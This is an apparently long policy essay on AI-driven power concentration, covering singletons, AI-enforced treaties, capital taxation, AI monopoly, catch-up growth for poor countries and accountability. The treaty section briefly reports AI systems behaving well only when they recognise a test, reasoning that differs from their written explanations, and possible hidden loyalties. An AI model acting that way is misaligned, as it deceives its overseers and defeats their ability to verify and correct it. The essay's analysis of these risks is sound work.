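A state, small group or single person with a large enough technological lead could harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources, and might then become a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up before anyone gains such a lead could distribute the benefits more fairly. This supports creating a broadly based authority early, but not letting whoever is ahead try to dominate.

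Other countries may also attack before the leader can finish. Guest and colleagues (2026) warn that if adversaries see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme preventive action, whether or not AI could give the United States that much power. Suppose a rival values its present position at 60, life under American dominance at 10 and the aftermath of a preventive attack at 30. It does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of American dominance is above 60 per cent. If it believed that a dominant America would leave it secure, and so valued that outcome at 40, it would never gain by attacking.

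Guest and colleagues therefore propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would show that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. Such a promise is hard to make credible. A leader might sincerely promise to respect its neighbours or share its wealth while it still needed their cooperation, then change its mind when it no longer did. An agreement could remove the danger only if it could still bind a leader powerful enough to ignore a normal treaty.

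### Burning the cosmic commons

In space, the first to arrive might take everything. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who settle a star system, build up resources and send out more ships, with nobody enforcing property rights in systems that are still empty. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

$$G=\frac{R}{C\,A}$$

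where $R$ is what the colony can spend on ships, $C$ is the cost of each ship and $A$ is the number that must set out for one to arrive.

If $G$ is 10, some colonies can give up part of that surplus to travel faster or leave sooner. They claim the next stars first, and their descendants face the same pressure until $G$ falls to 1. At that point, a colony might launch a thousand ships and lose 999 of them. The colonies at the frontier end up being those willing to sacrifice the most for speed, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson's model also leaves many resources unused behind the frontier, because the few people who remain there are in a hurry to catch up.

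Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what speed would cost a civilisation that could turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction $f$ of its resources into ships and uses the rest as fuel, their speed is

$$v=c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of light speed, 80 per cent of the resources become ships. At 99.5 per cent of light speed, only 10 per cent do. If two groups both sped up by this much, neither would gain on the other, but each would have seven-eighths fewer ships.

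Sandberg also gives reasons to expect a milder race. Ships that crossed vast distances in a few long journeys would pass through fewer generations than Hanson's colonists, so selection would have less time to change them. Rival groups may also gain little by leaving early. Over a billion light-years, a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light can make up a year's delay if it increases its speed by only a billionth of the speed of light. The groups might therefore wait until their technology stopped improving, which would give them time to negotiate. But if each side could see the other's plans, the richer side could reach every destination first, so the poorer side would have a reason to leave early and in secret.

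An agreement to divide up the stars would have to take effect before anyone left, because property rights would be very hard to enforce against ships travelling near the speed of light. Its enforcers would need to control launches but would not have to rule every settlement afterwards. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that each expedition could carry AI systems with stable values and agreed procedures for resolving later disputes. Hanson (2008) likewise expects behaviour on the frontier to depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

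### Evolution in a direction nobody chose

Competition can also change which people, firms and AI systems survive, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect the changes to be good. Suppose 99 per cent of an economy belongs to digital beings who spend some of their income on art and leisure, and their wealth grows by 90 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent belongs to beings who reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 100 per cent a year. The second group would own half the economy after about 90 years. At growth rates of 9 and 10 per cent, it would take about 500 years.

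A singleton could change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the faster-growing of two groups until both grew at the same rate. A treaty could impose the same tax, but a group that stayed outside could eventually outgrow all the members, so the treaty would have to cover everyone and last as long as the competition. Of Bostrom's four problems, this one comes closest to needing a dominant actor.

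The problem may be smaller for AI systems than for living things. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that AI systems will be equally good at gathering resources whatever they ultimately want. The art lovers could then have their AI systems reinvest everything and spend the proceeds on art later. That would protect patient art lovers, but anyone who wanted to enjoy art today would still fall behind.

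### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom begins his later argument for stronger global authority by imagining that nuclear bombs didn't require materials that are difficult to make, and that anyone could build one from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Somebody would eventually use one, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

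| What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Homemade nuclear bombs | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Powerful states gain by causing destruction | A safe nuclear first strike | Limits that states cannot break |
| Many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | Rules that every state enforces |
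| A technology has a danger that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution or good luck, since coordinated actors could make the same mistake |

Homemade weapons of mass destruction would require the most intrusive response. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such weapons even if punishment were certain. Among eight billion people, that is at least 8,000. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 per cent, about eight would still succeed. Even stopping 99.9999 per cent would leave a chance of nearly 1 per cent that at least one attack succeeded, which would be a serious risk if one attack could kill billions.

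Bostrom illustrates such policing by imagining that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. If the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The system might have to be in place before anyone discovered the danger, because a method for mass destruction could spread online within days. A dominant actor could build it without waiting for hundreds of governments to agree.

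But the hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that almost everybody strongly opposes, and to resolve disputes between states when failure would devastate civilisation. Separate national police forces could stop such acts if international inspectors made sure that every country took part. The hypothesis does not require a common tax system, religion or foreign policy. Bostrom notes that one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough, but this does not make it necessary.

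But voluntary cooperation would probably not be enough. If each of 195 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of running its part of the system properly, the chance that they all did would be about 14 per cent. Somebody would need the authority to make the others comply. Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the danger of oppression, and his argument is weaker the less likely the hypothesis is to be true.

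### Treaties that AI systems enforce

AI might be able to enforce agreements that governments could not otherwise trust. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could jointly design an AI system to carry out a compromise and give it the military power to enforce it. In Forethought's version, two countries would verify that all of each other's military and law-enforcement AI obeyed their treaty. If a general ordered an attack that the treaty forbade, the drones would not take off. The treaty could also have an end date.

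*Treaty-Following AI* sets out a more modest design, in which each state keeps its own AI agents and they follow its orders unless an order would breach the treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, consider their plausible readings, and consult earlier rulings if the text was unclear. It would refuse if it estimated that the chance of a breach was above an agreed limit. Inspections could be less intrusive than arms-control treaties normally need, because a state could show that its agents would comply and still keep some of their uses secret. The design could also make it harder for the leader to break a promise to share the benefits of AI once it no longer needed its partners.

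*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that AI systems able to make binding commitments could avoid common failures of human diplomacy. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes one way to make such commitments, which is to let programs read each other's code. A program could then agree to disarm if it could see that the other would disarm too. But today's AI systems consist mostly of learned numbers, and reading those numbers does not reveal what a system will do.

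For such a treaty to work, the parties would need to:

- train AI systems that keep to the treaty even when breaking it would help their own government;
- understand the systems well enough to detect hidden loyalties;
- confirm that the systems in use are the ones they inspected;
- find any powerful AI that a government has left out of the agreement.

*Treaty-Following AI* reports problems with the first two. Some AI systems behave well only when they recognise a test. A system's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer. In one set of experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law, but relied on unsuitable sources when they did it themselves. Better legal skill would help, but a highly skilled system could also find better excuses for what its government wanted.

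Checking the systems in use is hard because a government could replace an approved system after the inspectors left, or add hidden instructions. Attackers could also trick an honest system with false information. If the treaty covered only the army's AI, the government could give the same task to an intelligence agency. Inspectors would probably have to track advanced chips as well, which would bring back some of the intrusive monitoring that the treaty was supposed to avoid.

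### When enforcement becomes a singleton

A treaty strong enough to solve these problems may be a singleton. To meet Bostrom's definition, it would have to be secure from challenge and control enough other things, such as taxation and territory. A ban on one weapon, enforced by AI systems that no government could defeat, would be secure enough but might not control enough. An agreement that divided up the stars would allocate territory, and one that restrained evolution might have to tax everyone. If nobody could overturn them, both would come very close to meeting the definition.

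The objection shows that some benefits may require a singleton, but a singleton of this kind need not have a dominant actor in charge, because a self-enforcing code can count as one. How dangerous the arrangement would be depends on who could change the rules or redirect the enforcers. A treaty that nobody could change would be safe from a power-hungry official, but nobody could correct any mistakes in it.

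Enforcement may also have to cover governments that never agreed to the rules. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that some states might build superintelligence despite the danger, so the rest would have to strictly enforce a ban on frontier AI. A coalition strong enough to stop any country from building AI might be able to force it to do other things too. Worldwide surveillance would have the same problem, because cameras that could catch someone making a bomb could also be used against people organising a strike.

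Bostrom suggests dividing control, so that the surveillance system would work only if several independent parties gave permission. Suppose five governments each have a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse it and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified use. If all five must agree, the chance of misuse is 0.001 per cent, but they would block a justified use about 23 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, the chance is about 0.9 per cent for misuse and about 0.1 per cent for wrongly blocking a justified use. These figures depend on the governments judging independently, which they might not do if one of them supplied the others' AI.

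## Who would gain from a concentrated AI economy

It makes sense to judge the economic order separately from the political one, because an authority strong enough to stop arms races could still leave most people poor, and a company that answered to nobody might make everyone rich. A "concentrated" economy may mean one in which a few firms make most of the goods, a few people own those firms, a few people receive most of the income, or a few people make the decisions.

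### Sharing income without sharing control

Imagine 100 people whose robots produce 1,000 units of goods a year. One company makes 900 of them. Small businesses make the other 100 and pay everyone 1 unit each. Ten people own ten shares each in the company. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and the other owners' shares carry one, so the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes.

Without taxes, each owner receives 91 units a year and everyone else receives 1. If the government takes 80 per cent of the company's earnings and divides the money equally among all 100 people, each owner receives 26.2 units and everyone else 8.2. If the owners reinvest the 18 units they each still get from the company, everyone consumes the same amount.

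| What could be concentrated | Result after the tax |
|---|---|
| Production | One company makes 90% of the goods |
| Ownership | Ten people own the whole company |
| Income | The ten owners receive 26% of it, down from 91% |
| Consumption | Everyone consumes 8.2 units |
| Control | One person has 53% of the votes |

People in this society would consume equally, but the founder would still decide what most of the robots make, who can buy it and which research comes next. The company would also grow every year as its owners reinvested. If the founder ever refused to pay the tax, consumption would stay equal only if the government could still collect it.

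### Why automation moves income from labour to capital

Capital, such as a barber's chair, a lorry or a data centre, is everything productive except labour. In developed countries, owners of capital have usually received 20 to 40 per cent of income, and workers have received the rest.

Workers have kept their share of income because capital is of little use without them. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth lorry and hardly anything from its eleventh, so buying more lorries makes each lorry worth less and each driver worth more. But if lorries could drive, load and repair themselves, the eleventh would be about as useful as the tenth.

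Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, $\sigma$ is 2. In a standard model,

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}}=A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ is the amount of labour and $A$ is a constant. Suppose capital receives a third of income and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.5 per cent. If $\sigma$ is 2, it rises to 83 per cent. Most studies of past economies put $\sigma$ below 1, but machines that could do any job would push it far higher.

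### Whether a few families would end up with everything

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages, but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do all work.

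Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if the asset earns a large share of all income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, for example, and this hardly affects inequality. But if capital earned nearly all income, incomes would become more unequal, because few people own much capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which do not help build robots. Company shares would gain most from automation, and households own them very unequally.

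| Americans, ranked by wealth | Percentage of household-owned public shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

Small savers also have trouble buying into the fastest-growing firms, which often stay private for years. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today.

After full automation, differences in saving would keep widening the wealth gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year. One family reinvests 90 per cent of its earnings and the other reinvests 50 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year. After 50 years the first family is 33 times as rich as the second. Today a poor but talented founder can become richer than people who inherited fortunes, but that would end if AI systems founded the companies. Trammell and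 Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition and saved most, or to their heirs. They consider a global, steeply progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent this.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. He points out that this would require either that people had no advantage left in any job or that capital kept growing faster than labour forever. People add to their capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If advanced chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want another 3 per cent, new capital has to earn 33 per cent, however much already exists. Capital's share might instead settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

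This is a good objection to the claim that a few people would own everything, but it is weaker against the worry about inequality. If 70 per cent of national income went to owners of capital, and all capital were owned as unequally as public shares are, the richest 1 per cent of Americans would receive about 38 per cent of national income from capital alone.

Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt the workers it was meant to help. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax. A 50 per cent tax on returns means investments must earn 8 per cent before tax, so nobody funds those that would earn less. Workers then have less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because people could avoid it by saving less. The objection matters most while people live mainly on wages. If labour earned almost nothing, workers would have little pay to lose, and the government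 could pay the revenue directly to those who needed it.

Another reply, from Tom Holden, is that governments should tax consumption because people care about inequality in consumption. In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they note that it would still let ownership of capital concentrate completely. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to share income or control.

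The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, sees little wrong with inequality as such, and would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the fear that the rich will turn their wealth into power. But he thinks the whole debate rests on the unlikely assumption that AI systems better than people at everything would leave human property rights intact. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky likens relying on those rights to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea. If AI systems could own property, they might legally acquire nearly all the capital. Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore applies only to worlds where people still control both AI systems and the courts.

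### What concentration could gain and cost

A single AI producer would have some advantages. It would pay only once for training that rivals would otherwise each have to repeat. Its profits could fund research, which is also why governments grant inventors patents. Work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt suggests that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they cannot profit from their improvements. A government would also have only one company to audit and tax. Trammell and Patel mention a 2025 proposal by Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or perhaps one, and regulate them like utilities.

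The obvious danger is high prices. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $20 a day per customer to run, and $100-P$ people would use it at a daily price of $P$ dollars. Competition would push the price down to $20, and 80 people would use it. A monopolist would earn the most by charging $60, and only 40 would. The company would make $1,600 a day, but the people who would have used the service at $20 would lose $2,400 in benefits. The $800 difference is the value, above cost, that the service would have had for the 40 people priced out.

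A government could tax away the $1,600 and share it out, but the $800 would still be lost. If the company spent all its profit on research that would not otherwise have happened, the research would have to be worth at least $2,400, or one and a half times what it cost, to make up for the high price. Important discoveries could easily be worth that much, but research into keeping customers from leaving probably would not be.

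A dominant supplier could overcharge or, worse, refuse to serve a rival business, a critical newspaper or a whole country. It might also keep its best AI for itself and enter its customers' industries. Wealthy owners can also spend their profits on influence, and Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham admitting that some technology billionaires have begun to sway elections, pay for pardons and buy news media.

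AI could also encourage concentration by making information too easy to copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists and researchers will find it harder to earn a living if AI can extract the value of their work almost for free. Only organisations large enough to exploit new information themselves would then have much reason to produce it. Every merger would make them better at exploiting it, and in the extreme case only one actor might remain. The paper proposes that information producers bargain together over the use of their work, which could succeed as long as AI developers still needed new material from people.

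### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

In some industries, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Economists call this a natural monopoly, and the condition is

$$C(Q_1+Q_2)<C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

where $C$ is the cost of producing a given quantity. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may fit this description. Training a leading model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the cost per answer falls as the number of users rises. Users also supply data that can improve the model and attract more users, which could turn a small lead into an unassailable one.

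In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They suggest that a leading model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On those figures, serving the same customers would cost one firm $6 billion and two firms $7 billion in total. One firm is still cheaper, but the extra 17 per cent is small enough for a better or merely different product to justify it.

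Followers also spend much less than leaders. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model for just over $5 million, though that figure left out the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later.

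They also think user data matters much less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Success depends more on designing good problems than on having many users. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

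At the end of 2026, the best open model was only about three months behind the leading model, so a monopolist could not charge much for abilities that customers would soon be able to download. But the lag is longer on private tests and in cybersecurity, and a cheaper, slightly worse model is not always an adequate substitute. A company can get most of the benefit of AI accounting from a slightly older model, but if it relies on one to defend its network, it may lose to an attacker with a newer model.

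Their argument also leaves out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. Competition between AI developers could leave most of the profit with a chip designer such as Nvidia. An intelligence explosion would be a bigger problem for the argument, since even a developer three months behind the leader might then have nothing comparable to sell.

Goldstein and Salib describe one future in which AI companies are enormous but not especially profitable. World output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Fierce competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, so they earn a combined $400 billion, about 0.06 per cent of world output. Most of the gains go to everybody else, and wealth may become more equal. Yet the four companies would perform about 6 per cent of the world's economic activity. This could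 give them great power despite their low profits, and taxing those profits would not reduce that power much.

### What late adoption could cost poor countries

Cheap AI would reach some countries sooner than others. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about 5 times as high as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high, because the benefits of industrialisation reached Britain first. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by Coefficient Giving, which funds work on global poverty and AI risk, estimates the harm a similar delay would cause this time.

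The model treats an economy as a large number of tasks, each of which goes either to people or to machines:

$$Y=\frac{K^{f}\,L^{1-f}}{f^{f}\,(1-f)^{1-f}}$$

Here $Y$ is output and $f$ is the share of tasks that machines do. Doubling capital raises output by 26 per cent if $f$ is a third, and by 87 per cent if $f$ is 0.9. Growth therefore speeds up as machines take over more tasks.

In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate everything, and their growth rises to about 18 per cent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. Poor countries also pay more to borrow and often lack reliable electricity. The lag is

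$$D=h\log_2 R$$

where $h$ is the number of years it takes for the cost of doing a task by machine to halve and $R$ is how much less favourable the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poorer country. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the lag is about ten years.

Falling behind by a given number of years lowers a country's income by a much larger share when growth is fast. At 2 per cent growth, being ten years behind makes a country's income about 18 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. At 18 per cent growth, the same delay divides its income by $1.18^{10}$, or about 5.2. The full model gives a similar result, with average incomes in poorer countries after 25 years at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

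The shortfall for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, compared with current world output of about $110 trillion a year. Coefficient Giving estimates that each year of faster adoption would be worth $42.6 trillion, which is equivalent to saving 115 million lives under its method of valuing income.

These figures compare late adoption with immediate adoption. Even with late adoption, people in poor countries would become much richer than they are now. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, and many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to it. If growth reached only 5 per cent, a ten-year lag would reduce incomes by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 5.2. The estimate also depends on robots being able to do most physical work. If they could not, poor countries could specialise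 in it, since they have many young workers.

The outcome after the 25 years is also uncertain. The gap might close if poor countries could copy new ideas for free, or stay open if growth depended on expensive machines. Trammell and Patel are pessimistic about the gap closing. Poor countries have been catching up because imported equipment made their underused workers much more productive, but that gain would disappear once production did not need workers. Natural resources would not make up the difference, since they earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

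A leader that restricted exports to preserve its dominance would lengthen the lag. In this model, even one extra year would do tens of trillions of dollars of damage to people who had no say in the decision.

### Countries with nothing to bargain with

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht worries more about bargaining power than about poverty. American voters can tax or regulate the companies that build the best AI, but people in the 193 countries without such a company cannot. They might live comfortably but have little to offer the leading countries and no way to resist them.

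They could also lose access to the best AI. Developers worry that foreign customers will copy or misuse their models, and may not have enough computing power to serve everyone. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included nobody outside the United States. The Trump administration objected when the company wanted to expand the list. It later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

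The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* is more optimistic about countries that do not build leading models. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users of generative AI in late 2025, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth. Countries can also gain influence by controlling an essential part of the supply chain, as China does with critical minerals. But using AI well raises a country's income without giving it control over its AI supplier, and the supplier may eventually find a substitute for the minerals.

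Leicht thinks middle-sized economies would make things worse by protecting inferior domestic AI companies, since businesses that had to use them would fall behind. He suggests that these countries offer electricity and sites for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models, and strengthen their positions in industries the leader still needs, such as chip-making equipment, robots and medicines. A data centre on a country's soil gives the host leverage, because the owner would lose a costly investment by breaking the deal. It would protect the host much less from a dominant actor that could seize the building.

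### Taxes, public stakes and promises

Every scheme for sharing the gains depends on somebody being able to make the owners comply.

| Scheme | What it shares | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax paid out in cash | Income | A government that can collect it every year |
| Tax on capital paid out in shares | Income and ownership | The same, plus agreement between countries so that capital cannot move away |
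| Public stake without votes | Income | Courts that can make the company pay dividends |
| Public stake with votes | Income and control | Managers and AI systems that obey the shareholders |
| Windfall clause | Income | A court that the company cannot ignore |

Capital taxes are already hard to collect because investors can move their money abroad, and automation would make moving it easier. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5 per cent a year and puts all new earnings into the other country, it takes about a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the capital as the first. At 100 per cent a year, it takes less than a year. A tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Taxing land avoids the problem because nobody can move it,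 but land and other natural resources earn too little to pay for much redistribution.

A dominant state could tax capital more easily, since capital would have nowhere else to go. This is a real economic argument for a single authority, but it works only if that authority collects the tax, because nobody could make a dominant company pay what it owes.

Public ownership attracted support across American politics in 2026. In June, President Trump told reporters that it would be "a beautiful thing" to make the public a partner in AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a much larger plan that month, under which the public would own half of the country's largest AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would cover AI companies with annual sales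 above $200 million (Fortune, 2026). A 5 per cent dividend on $7 trillion would bring in $350 billion a year, enough to pay each American about $1,000.

The plan would also share control. Companies would hand over stock instead of cash, and Newsday reports that a seven-person commission would use the public's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not enthusiastic. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a much smaller public stake of 5 per cent (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). That would share some income but give the public almost no additional control. It could even weaken public control, because a government that owned shares would lose money whenever its regulations lowered their value. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should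 Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation.

Larger stakes carry the opposite risk. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points to how much power the commissioners would have. The president would nominate them, subject to Senate approval, so a president with a loyal Senate could gain influence over every large AI company. An alliance between an elected leader and a top AI company is already one of the likelier routes to rule by a tiny group. Letting citizens elect the commissioners, or giving each citizen voting shares, would spread control more widely.

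A national fund also leaves out foreigners. Norway can invest its oil money for its own citizens because the oil is Norwegian, but most countries have no leading AI company of their own to take a share in. They could buy shares on the open market, and the British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026). A foreign shareholder in an American company would still depend on American courts and on the American government's willingness to let dividends leave the country.

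The windfall clause, proposed in 2020 by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is meant to benefit people everywhere. AI companies would voluntarily sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits far larger than any company has ever earned. A company might agree because such profits seem unlikely and the promise costs nothing until they arrive. If a company pledged half of its annual profits above 1 per cent of world output, and earned $3.1 trillion when output was $110 trillion, it would owe $1 trillion, or about $125 for each person on Earth.

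If competition kept profits as thin as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, each company would earn only about 0.015 per cent of world output, too little to trigger the clause. A company with large enough profits to trigger it might also be powerful enough to break its commitment. Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, told the Future of Life Institute that the clause is a contractual commitment, so it would need a court with power over the company. The clause is therefore most useful if a company becomes extraordinarily rich but still has to obey the law.

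A dominant actor could at least afford to be generous. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, paying $20,000 a year to each of eight billion people would take about 1.5 per cent of output. Mowshowitz expects most small groups in control would redistribute something while keeping their power. But he calls such payments charity once the recipients have no leverage, and whoever paid them could reduce them or attach conditions at any time.

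## Whether a dominant actor could be held to account

If a dominant actor could cut everyone's income whenever it liked, people would need some way to make it keep its promises. The political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into three parts, which Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls information, debate and judgment. By this test, a powerful actor is accountable if outsiders can find out what it did, demand reasons and impose consequences.

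| Actor | Who gets information | Who can demand reasons | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Journalists, auditors, opposition parties | Parliament and the courts | Voters and judges |
| Central bank | Anyone who reads its minutes and the inflation figures | Committees of the legislature | Politicians who choose its next leaders |
| AI company | Mostly people the company admits | Its board, and sometimes courts and legislators | Customers, courts and governments, if they choose to act |
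| Dominant actor | Whoever it allows | Whoever it agrees to answer | Nobody outside it |

Central banks can be held to account even though nobody elects them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the checks on them work independently of each other. A bank that explains its decisions badly must still send its governor to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can still replace the governor. The checks also work because legislators can hire their own economists and see whether inflation is on target.

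On accountability, Rost gives high marks to the American Food and Drug Administration, which can recall medical devices that use AI, and to international nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and report a country to the UN Security Council. AI companies' voluntary commitments do much worse, failing on every condition. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. These ratings are one analyst's judgement of the position in early 2026. Governments could still pass laws against an AI company or seize its computers, so it faces possible penalties even if nobody has planned them.

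A dominant actor would have much less to fear. An entirely selfish actor has a reason to behave when

$$d\,s\,L>G$$

where $G$ is what it would gain from an abuse, $d$ is the chance that outsiders discover the abuse, $s$ is the chance that they act after hearing its excuses, and $L$ is what it would then lose. Suppose the abuse would gain it 10 points. A government that faces a 50 per cent chance of discovery, a 60 per cent chance of punishment after discovery and a loss of 40 points expects to lose 12, so it holds back. For a dominant actor, $L$ is close to zero. Everyone on Earth could know about the abuse and condemn it, and the actor would still come out ahead.

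Without consequences, the other conditions would probably fail too. A ruler whom nobody can punish for secrecy can stop publishing accounts. It might still be honest out of conscience or a desire to be admired, but people would then be relying on its character.

A dominant actor would be easier to hold to account if it had real elections. Its voters could remove its leaders as long as soldiers, officials and AI systems complied with the result, but people outside a dominant coalition would still have no vote.

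Superhuman AI could make even a non-dominant actor harder to hold to account. Publishing records, questioning officials and punishing failures are useful only if overseers can judge what they see. Rost argues that these checks would start to fail together once an AI system far surpassed the people overseeing it. Better tools might let people read hidden reasoning, but they would not help with reasoning that no human could follow.

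### Why rulers have needed the people they rule

Formal accountability depends on rulers needing taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People can also leave, or ask why they live worse than those in other countries.

Suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 80 of them from taxes on workers. A three-month general strike would cost it 20 units, or a fifth of its revenue. If AI then raised its revenue to 1,000 units while workers still paid 80, the same strike would cost it only 2 per cent of its revenue. The government could then ignore the workers, even though they would be no poorer.

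In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to give governments and companies reasons to stop investing in people. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their people because most of their money comes from oil. A selfish ruler will spend 10 units on a child's schooling if the child grows up to pay 15 in taxes. If a machine does the job that child would have done, the ruler gets nothing back.

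The comparison with oil is only suggestive. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) also found little sign that oil made countries more authoritarian over the long run. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and AI could do that work too. AI may therefore give a ruler more freedom than the history of oil suggests.

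In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how this loss of influence could spread from one part of society to another. Citizens who lose bargaining power at work would normally ask the government for help. But if the government also depended on AI companies for revenue and AI systems for administration, it would have less reason to listen. Culture might not help either if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

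AI could also weaken the pressure that emigration puts on a government. East Germany lost so many workers to the West that it built a wall in 1961 to keep the rest in. A government whose robots did all the work could let its critics leave without losing workers it needed. Emigration would still save the people who left, if they had somewhere to go.

### When nobody is left to correct a mistake

Bostrom compares a singleton to putting all the eggs in one basket, because if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does. A failing state has neighbours that can overtake it, invade it or pass on inventions it failed to make, but a bad singleton has none.

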